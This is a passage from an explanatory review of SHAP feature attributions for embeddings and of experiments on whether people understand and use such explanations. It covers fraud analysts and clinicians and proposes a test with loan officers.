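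Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Latent SHAP*, designed a method that needs only the one-way map. It makes many altered inputs by mixing the input being explained with background examples, then records the model's output and the readable features of each. To find v for a coalition of readable features, it takes the readable features of the background examples and overwrites the present ones with their values from the input being explained. It estimates the output for each resulting combination from the recorded inputs with similar readable features, giving closer ones more weight. A regression like KernelSHAP's then produces the attributions. (The paper prints the weights from the Shapley formula where the regression needs the Shapley kernel. Taken literally, the fit would not return Shapley values.)

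They first tested this on a simulated problem with eight features and a logistic regression classifier. The map was PCA, which is reversible, so they could calculate the correct attributions with ordinary KernelSHAP. With 200 background examples, Latent SHAP's attributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the correct ones. Small errors in the map reduced the similarity to between 0.78 and 0.90. Attributing to the original inputs and converting the attributions afterwards did very poorly.

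Estimates with a similarity of 0.93 can still be wrong about individual features. If the correct attributions are 10 and 3, estimates of 10 and −0.8 have that similarity, but the second has the wrong sign. Principal components also have no meaning that people can read, so the test checked only whether the calculation was accurate.

The second test used photographs of celebrities. One network predicted whether people had labelled a face as attractive, and another predicted 39 named features, such as smiling or heavy makeup. Bitton and colleagues judged individual explanations by eye and found them more informative than heat maps over pixels. They also checked that the attributions agreed with correlations in the data. For example, heavy makeup went with higher attractiveness labels and received positive attributions. But a method that reported those correlations without using the classifier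 would pass the same check. In one explanation, high cheekbones was the seventh most important feature with 50 background examples but dropped out of the top nine with 150.

Averaging over similar examples has a more basic problem. Suppose letters that mention steady work also tend to be long, and the lender's classifier rewards only length. Latent SHAP could then give the credit to steady work. For embeddings, the mixed inputs may also match no possible text.

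### Projecting onto chosen concepts

*PiCo* (She, Blake and colleagues, 2026) looks for directions that correspond to known physical quantities in satellite-image embeddings of 768 or 1,024 components. The researchers simulated 21,000 images of forests with known values for seven concepts, such as leaf water, chlorophyll and canopy height. They then used a linear regression on the embeddings of these images to find one direction for each concept. Projecting a real image's embedding onto these directions reduces it to seven numbers, one for each concept.

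The researchers then trained a new classifier on the seven numbers and computed its SHAP values exactly, since seven inputs form only 128 coalitions. With two of the embedding models, the new classifier kept 92.8% to 93.8% of the original classifier's accuracy in distinguishing broadleaf forest, conifers and cleared land. For tree species, it kept only 70.0% to 83.0%, so the original classifiers must have used information that the seven numbers lacked.

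The SHAP values explain the new classifier, which may work differently from the original even if its accuracy is similar. For example, if the original is right about 90 forest plots in 100 and the new one about 84, the new one has 93% of the original's accuracy. But if they make their mistakes on different plots, they disagree about 26 of them. Reporting how often the two classifiers agree would be more informative. She and colleagues suggest using the full embedding for predictions and the concepts only for explanation, and acknowledge that such explanations are approximate.

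They tested the directions themselves more thoroughly. In simulations of forests reconstructed from real sites, the projections for leaf water and dry matter correlated with the true values at 0.67 to 0.82 for the two models that use infrared light. For models limited to red, green and blue, the dry-matter correlation was about zero, so the researchers expected such models to have trouble distinguishing dry vegetation from bare soil. When they removed all wavelengths except red, green and blue, R² on real field measurements fell by 19% to 21% for dry vegetation and bare ground, but only by 6% and 11% for green vegetation. An engineer could use such results to choose between embedding models.

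Even so, a direction's name can mislead. Spruce has dense foliage, but both models gave it the lowest projection of any conifer on the direction for leaf area index, which measures leaf area per unit of ground. Dense spruce crowns may shade themselves and reflect less infrared light, which could lower the projection just as sparse foliage would. A forester who knows this can reinterpret the low projection instead of concluding from the label that the spruce has few leaves.

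### Letting the model suggest the concepts

PiCo can only report concepts that someone thought of in advance. The relevant-subspace methods of Chormai and colleagues, which found the court, outfits, faces and ball behind the class "basketball", choose directions by how much they contribute to the model's output, and people name them afterwards. To test the method, the researchers removed image patches in the order each explanation ranked them and measured how quickly the output fell. A lower score means a faster fall. With Shapley-based attributions on one image network, an undivided explanation scored 5.54, four random subspaces 2.96 and the four learned ones 2.52, so most of the improvement came from dividing the explanation, even at random. With another attribution method on the same network, the scores were 5.97, 4.07 and 2.81, so learning the subspaces accounted for more of the improvement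 than it did with the Shapley-based attributions.

The test shows that the subspaces point to different image regions that affect the output, but not that a name such as "outfits" is correct for a subspace. The method needs access to an intermediate layer of the network. A lender that owns its classifier can apply the same idea to stored embeddings, but it needs some of the original letters to learn what each subspace represents.

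A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each embedding vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection, which can contain more directions than the embedding has components. The directions need not be perpendicular, so the network can in principle separate concepts that share components. The amount of each active direction can then serve as a player in the Shapley calculation.

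In the earlier example, the letter's embedding was (0, 5), made up of 3 units of steady work and 4 of repayment plan, and the classifier gave it 10 points. Suppose an autoencoder recovers all 3 units of steady work but only 3.5 of repayment plan. The rebuilt vector is (0.3, 4.6), which scores 9.5. The attributions are 6 for steady work, 3.5 for repayment plan and 0.5 for the part of the vector that the autoencoder missed. The explanation should list that missed part as a separate player, because otherwise it describes the rebuilt vector instead of the real one. The concept names can also be wrong, because a person or another language model has to infer them from the texts in which each direction is most active.

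### Checking the map

Every method for bare vectors depends on a map from numbers to meanings, and good test-set accuracy is not enough to show that the map is right. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tested a common way of validating such maps. Researchers train a model to take a word's embedding and predict features that people have listed for the word, such as "stings" or "made of wood". They treat successful predictions as evidence that the embedding contains those meanings.

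In one dataset of 541 words, the predictions scored 0.25 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Predicting the features from themselves by the same procedure scored only slightly higher, at 0.27. When the researchers replaced each word's correct category with a random one, the score fell only to 0.23. They conclude that the geometry of the dataset, including how rarely most features occur and how words cluster, explains the predictions' success better than meaning does.

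Their numbers support a more limited conclusion. The random categories left all the other features intact, so an average over all features could not fall much. Real features were also clearly easier to predict than shuffled ones, although Abdelhalim and colleagues say the shuffled features scored nearly as well. Shuffled features scored 0.10 and real ones 0.25 on this dataset, 0.06 and 0.18 on a second, and 0.30 and 0.74 on a third, which uses a rank correlation. Still, the 0.10 for shuffled features, compared with 0.01 for pure noise, shows that some of the success has nothing to do with meaning. A score averaged over many features can also hide a failure on the one that matters.

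A lender that wants to explain letters through concepts should therefore train the same map on shuffled labels, report accuracy for each concept separately, and test the map on letters from a different source. If the text is available, the lender can also remove the sentences about steady work, recompute the embedding, and check that the concept's value and the classifier's score both change as the explanation implies.

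Such tests can establish whether an explanation matches the model, and the best experiments on hidden words and deleted prompts do this. None of the experiments here measured what readers learned. HotpotQA's annotators marked the sentences needed for an answer but didn't judge SPEX's explanations, and Latent SHAP's developers assessed their own face explanations. A loan officer can read "steady work: +6", but we can't tell from these results whether reading this would help her predict the model's next decision or notice when it was wrong.

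## Whether people understand and use SHAP explanations: experiments with people

Researchers have tested SHAP explanations on crowd workers, fraud analysts and doctors, but measured different things. Some checked whether SHAP divides credit the way people would. Others tested whether people could use an explanation to predict what a model will do or judge how good it is. Fewer measured whether people made better decisions with the explanation than without it. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another. A loan officer might find an attribution natural but be unable to predict the next applicant's score, or might predict every score correctly but approve the wrong applicants.

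### Agreement with people's own explanations

Lundberg and Lee ran two experiments for their 2017 paper on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks. In one, 30 people divided the sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. In the other, 52 people read about three men who were paid as a group according to the highest number of questions any of them got right. The men got five, four and zero questions right, so the group earned $5, which participants divided among the three men. In both experiments, the most common answer was much closer to SHAP's than to LIME's or DeepLIFT's.

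For the three men, SHAP splits the first $4 equally between the two who got at least four questions right, then gives the last dollar to the first man, so they get $3, $2 and $0. But people could reach the same answers by simpler rules. Fever and cough are interchangeable, so anyone who splits the score equally gives each of them 1. Dividing the $5 in proportion to the men's scores gives $2.78 and $2.22, which round to $3 and $2. The paper reports only the most common answer, not how many people gave it.

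The participants also knew exactly how the score or the money was worked out. Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should match one from a person who understands the model. On that assumption, the results are some evidence that Shapley values feel natural in games with two or three named players. We can't tell from these results whether someone who doesn't know the model can learn anything from the attributions.

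### Judging a model from its explanations

An experiment on what readers learn from an explanation needs people who don't already know the model. It also needs a control group, because participants may do well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) used random attributions as a placebo in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*.

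The researchers recruited 796 people on Mechanical Turk and showed each of them ten pairs of bar charts. Each pair explained how two models had predicted the price of an Airbnb rental, and participants chose the model they thought would be more accurate in the real world. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Both were tested on New York listings, so the New York model was always the right choice. Depending on their group, participants saw SHAP values, random numbers, or the feature importances from ridge or lasso, two kinds of linear regression that people often consider easy to interpret. Half the groups worked with 19 numeric features, and the other half with a sparser dataset that had eight more.

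| Correct answers | SHAP | Random | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With 19 features | 52.6% | 49.5% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| With sparse data | 69.5% | 60.2% | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Overall | 61.6% | 54.8% | 54.2% | 50.9% |

On the sparse data, SHAP's 69.5% is only 9.3 points above the placebo, though it is almost 20 points above chance. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people who learned nothing from the charts picked the model with the lower displayed error, even though the instructions warned against this. That strategy would have been right in six of the ten sparse examples and five of the ten others, close to the placebo groups' scores.

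With 19 features, SHAP's lead over the placebo was 3.1 points. Each group gave about 1,000 answers, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The number of features in the chart, which varied from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect. Dinu and colleagues call the benefit of attributions marginal. A gain of 9 points is arguably useful for novices looking at a bar chart, though it is hard to tell from the experiment when to expect it. The researchers also concede that they measured only whether a novice could pick the more accurate of two models.

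Explanations may even distract people from a task they can already do. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers whether film reviews were positive and whether Wikipedia articles were promotional. Some workers saw plain text, while others saw text with highlights on the tenth that had the highest attributions, either as separate words or as whole sentences. The model was nearly always right, so finding the true label was almost the same task as predicting the model's output.

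On film reviews, workers were right 87% of the time with no highlighting, 84% with highlighted sentences and 80% with highlighted words. The differences among the three groups were statistically significant. On Wikipedia articles, the figures were 62%, 65% and 61%, and the differences were not significant. Neither of the direct comparisons of accuracy met the threshold Zafar and colleagues had set, though they conclude that people understand sentences significantly better than words. It is clearer that highlighting did not help with the reviews, perhaps because most people can recognise a positive review without it.

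### Explanations that only their developers have judged

Critics of attribution research complain that researchers often declare a new method successful after looking at some of its explanations themselves. Bitton and colleagues did this with their explanations of celebrity faces, for example. The critics also doubt that attributions teach users more than seeing what the model does on ordinary test examples.

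*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) describes an experiment relevant to both complaints. The researchers asked 320 lay people to decide whether an image classifier had labelled a picture correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence in it. Some also saw a heat map of the important pixels, and others saw three similar training images from the predicted class. One group's heat maps served as a kind of placebo, because they came from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier.

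| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct, everyday images | Correct, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heat map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Similar images helped most with everyday objects, but they made people worse at judging dog breeds. These totals include pictures that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier. On unaltered everyday pictures alone, heat maps raised accuracy from about 85% to 89%. That average includes the heat maps of the most prominent object, so the maps may have helped by drawing people's attention to the object rather than by teaching them about the classifier.

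We can learn little about SHAP from the experiment, because Nguyen and colleagues dropped the method after a pilot study in which its heat maps were too noisy to be useful. They also found that three common automatic scores, which check whether a heat map overlaps a box drawn by a person, correlated poorly with how well people did. Developers therefore can't answer the critics just by replacing their own judgement with a score of this kind.

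Defenders of attribution can reasonably reply that pixels are poor features to show a person, and that Dinu and colleagues got a better result with named features. They can also cite at least one practical success that the critics acknowledge, in which attributions to words helped people find inputs that fooled a text classifier, though it took a lot of work.

### How readers misjudge highlighted words

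Readers can also perceive a different attribution from the one shown. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, showed 150 Wikipedia sentences to 100 people on Mechanical Turk. The words had coloured backgrounds, with stronger colours for higher attributions, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. Of the participants, 64 saw random attributions and 36 saw SHAP values.

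A word's length, capitalisation and grammatical role affected its rating, as did the number of sentences the participant had already rated. If people read the colours accurately, only the word's own colour should affect its rating. An earlier study of restaurant reviews found the same effects with another attribution method.

Neighbouring words also affected how important a word seemed to readers. In the experiment with random attributions, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, because readers treat "New York" as a unit. A strongly coloured neighbour that did not belong to the same phrase made the word seem less important. With SHAP values, neighbours also influenced the ratings, though the pattern differed between left and right neighbours.

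These biases seem modest. In the random experiment, the word's own colour was by far the strongest predictor of its rating. Jacovi and colleagues limit their claims to English text, lay readers and coloured words, so a table of numbers might not produce the same errors. Treating "New York" as a single player would avoid the problem for that phrase, but it would also change the Shapley values.

Training in data science doesn't seem to prevent people from misreading SHAP explanations. Kaur and colleagues reported in 2020 that data scientists often took the output of SHAP and another explanation tool at face value, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

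### Two trials with fraud analysts

People rarely need to predict a model's output at work, so researchers have also tested explanations on real decisions. In an early trial led by Lundberg, five anaesthetists judged patients' risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. They did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than without either. But they never saw the predictions without the explanations, so the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions.

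In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three professional fraud analysts reviewed card payments to an online shop, mainly ones where the shop's own model was uncertain. They saw the transaction data alone, the data with the model's risk score, or the data and score with an explanation. Each explanation described the six features with the largest attributions in plain language, with red for features that raised the risk and green for features that lowered it.

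The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the data alone, 51.0% with the score, and 59.7% with the score and SHAP. The 8.7-point gain from adding SHAP was not statistically significant, and at best it recovered part of the accuracy lost when the analysts saw the score. They took about 60 seconds per transaction with the data alone, 45 with the score, and 46 with the score and SHAP.

The trial was unrealistic in a few ways. Half the payments were fraudulent, far more than the analysts would normally see, and the results gave equal weight to mistakes on cheap and expensive orders. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the trial with the same three analysts but new payments in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, let analysts escalate doubtful payments to a senior colleague,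 and used 500 payments for each condition.

Their main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. Approving a fraudulent $100 order counted as a $300 loss, because of penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. Refusing a genuine $100 order counted as an $80 loss, since the customer might pay another way. The researchers also added two placebos. One listed random features from the model, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp or the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

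| Shown to analysts | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 s |

This time the score improved accuracy and saved time. Adding SHAP explanations took 16 more seconds per payment and did not improve decisions. Analysts escalated 3.2% of payments with SHAP and 2.2% with the score alone. Because the times include ten minutes for each escalated payment, the extra escalations account for about 6 of the 16 seconds. Analysts presumably spent the other 10 reading the explanation.

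The analysts nevertheless rated the information as high quality more often with SHAP (64% of payments) than with the score alone (54%). SHAP would have seemed successful if they had been asked only for their opinions. Their ratings fell sharply for the random and irrelevant explanations, so they could tell these from sensible ones, but they decided about equally well with either kind.

Three analysts are too few to support a firm conclusion. Amarasinghe and colleagues also ran the conditions in sequence, with SHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last. The analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw the placebos, which could be why the placebos slowed them down less. In interviews, analysts said that the explanations helped them see where to look, but that they wanted more information.

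Part of the difficulty may be that the explanations list only six features. According to *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), which analysed this task further, analysts may consider all the features about equally important when a payment is legitimate. Most payments are legitimate, so the list may leave out much of what an analyst wants to check before approving one.

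### Clinicians: acceptance or better decisions

Most of the newer experiments come from medicine. *Clinical XAI*, a review of 97 studies published from 2019 to 2024, found that SHAP with tree models was the most popular choice for tabular health records, but that only a minority of papers reported any validation involving clinicians. Researchers who do involve clinicians often just ask for their opinions.

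Three papers from 2026 took this approach. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP increased their trust in a model that detects abnormal heartbeats, and 9 said they would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid. All 12 saw the same reports, so there was no comparison group without SHAP. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians rated different statements about the SHAP plots, and the average ratings ranged from 3.60 to 4.60. As the paper notes, these ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit.

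The third paper, *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, reports interviews with heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff. Most supported SHAP, although several didn't understand the units until someone explained them, and some wanted to see the normal range for each measurement. One clinician approved of an explanation because the blood marker it ranked highest was the one they would have guessed. But an explanation can also match a doctor's expectations when the prediction is wrong, which may make the error harder to notice.

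Studies with a proper comparison have been less encouraging. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found no significant change in satisfaction, trust or understanding when health professionals saw an explanation as well as the model's output. Explanations may have helped in cases where they felt less sure what to do, but the effect wasn't significant (p = 0.056). In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, advice from a model changed the doses that doctors prescribed, but also showing them the importance of each feature made no substantial difference. Doctors who said the explanations were useful were no more likely to be influenced by them, which is consistent with the results for the fraud analysts.

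A 2025 trial in npj Digital Medicine was more favourable to SHAP. Clinicians saw a model's result alone, with a SHAP plot, or with both a SHAP plot and a written clinical explanation. They followed the model's advice most closely when they had both explanations and least closely when they had the result alone.

This result is evidence that clinicians accepted more of the model's advice, but it doesn't show that they made better decisions. Suppose a doctor plans to give a patient 2 units of a drug, the model recommends 6, and the doctor settles on 4. The doctor has moved halfway towards the advice, and a measure of acceptance would be the same whether the right dose was 6, in which case the explanation helped, or 2, in which case it did harm. Clinicians also accepted more advice when the SHAP plot came with the medical reasoning in words, which suggests that the plot was not enough by itself.

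Explanations risk persuading people without helping them make better decisions. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) describes a study in Nature Medicine in which adding explanations sometimes did more harm than good when primary care doctors and lay people looked at medical images with help from AI. The article doesn't say that the explanations used SHAP, so the result is a warning about explanations in general. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), who studied how sonographers respond to a model's predictions, say that the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions is still poorly understood.

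### No experiment on embedding components

All these experiments used features that people could read or see, such as symptoms, room counts, words and blood tests. No controlled study appears to have measured what people learn or decide when shown attributions to the components of an embedding. Zafar and colleagues varied the size of the unit, but people can read both words and sentences. Even the irrelevant details in the fraud trial had ordinary names, which is how the analysts could tell they were irrelevant. The case against attributions to components therefore relies on the mathematical argument and on reports from practice, including the difficulties that Zytek and colleagues had with unclear features.

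An experiment would be fairly easy to run. The lender could give loan officers an applicant's letter and its score. One group would also see an attribution for each sentence, a second would see an attribution for each embedding component, and a third would see no attributions. As a placebo, a fourth group would see the component attributions with their labels shuffled, so that the −12 for component 217 might appear next to component 88. All the officers would predict how the score changes when the applicant edits the letter, and look for a fault that the researchers had planted in the model.

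An officer who has never seen these components before can't tell the real list from the shuffled one, so at first both should be equally useful. The real list could become more useful only if officers learned from experience, for instance by noticing that component 217 is strongly negative whenever a letter mentions missed payments. If the researchers shuffled the labels differently for each letter, only officers with the real labels could learn such patterns. With 768 components, learning them would probably take a great many letters, but the experiment would show whether anyone manages it.
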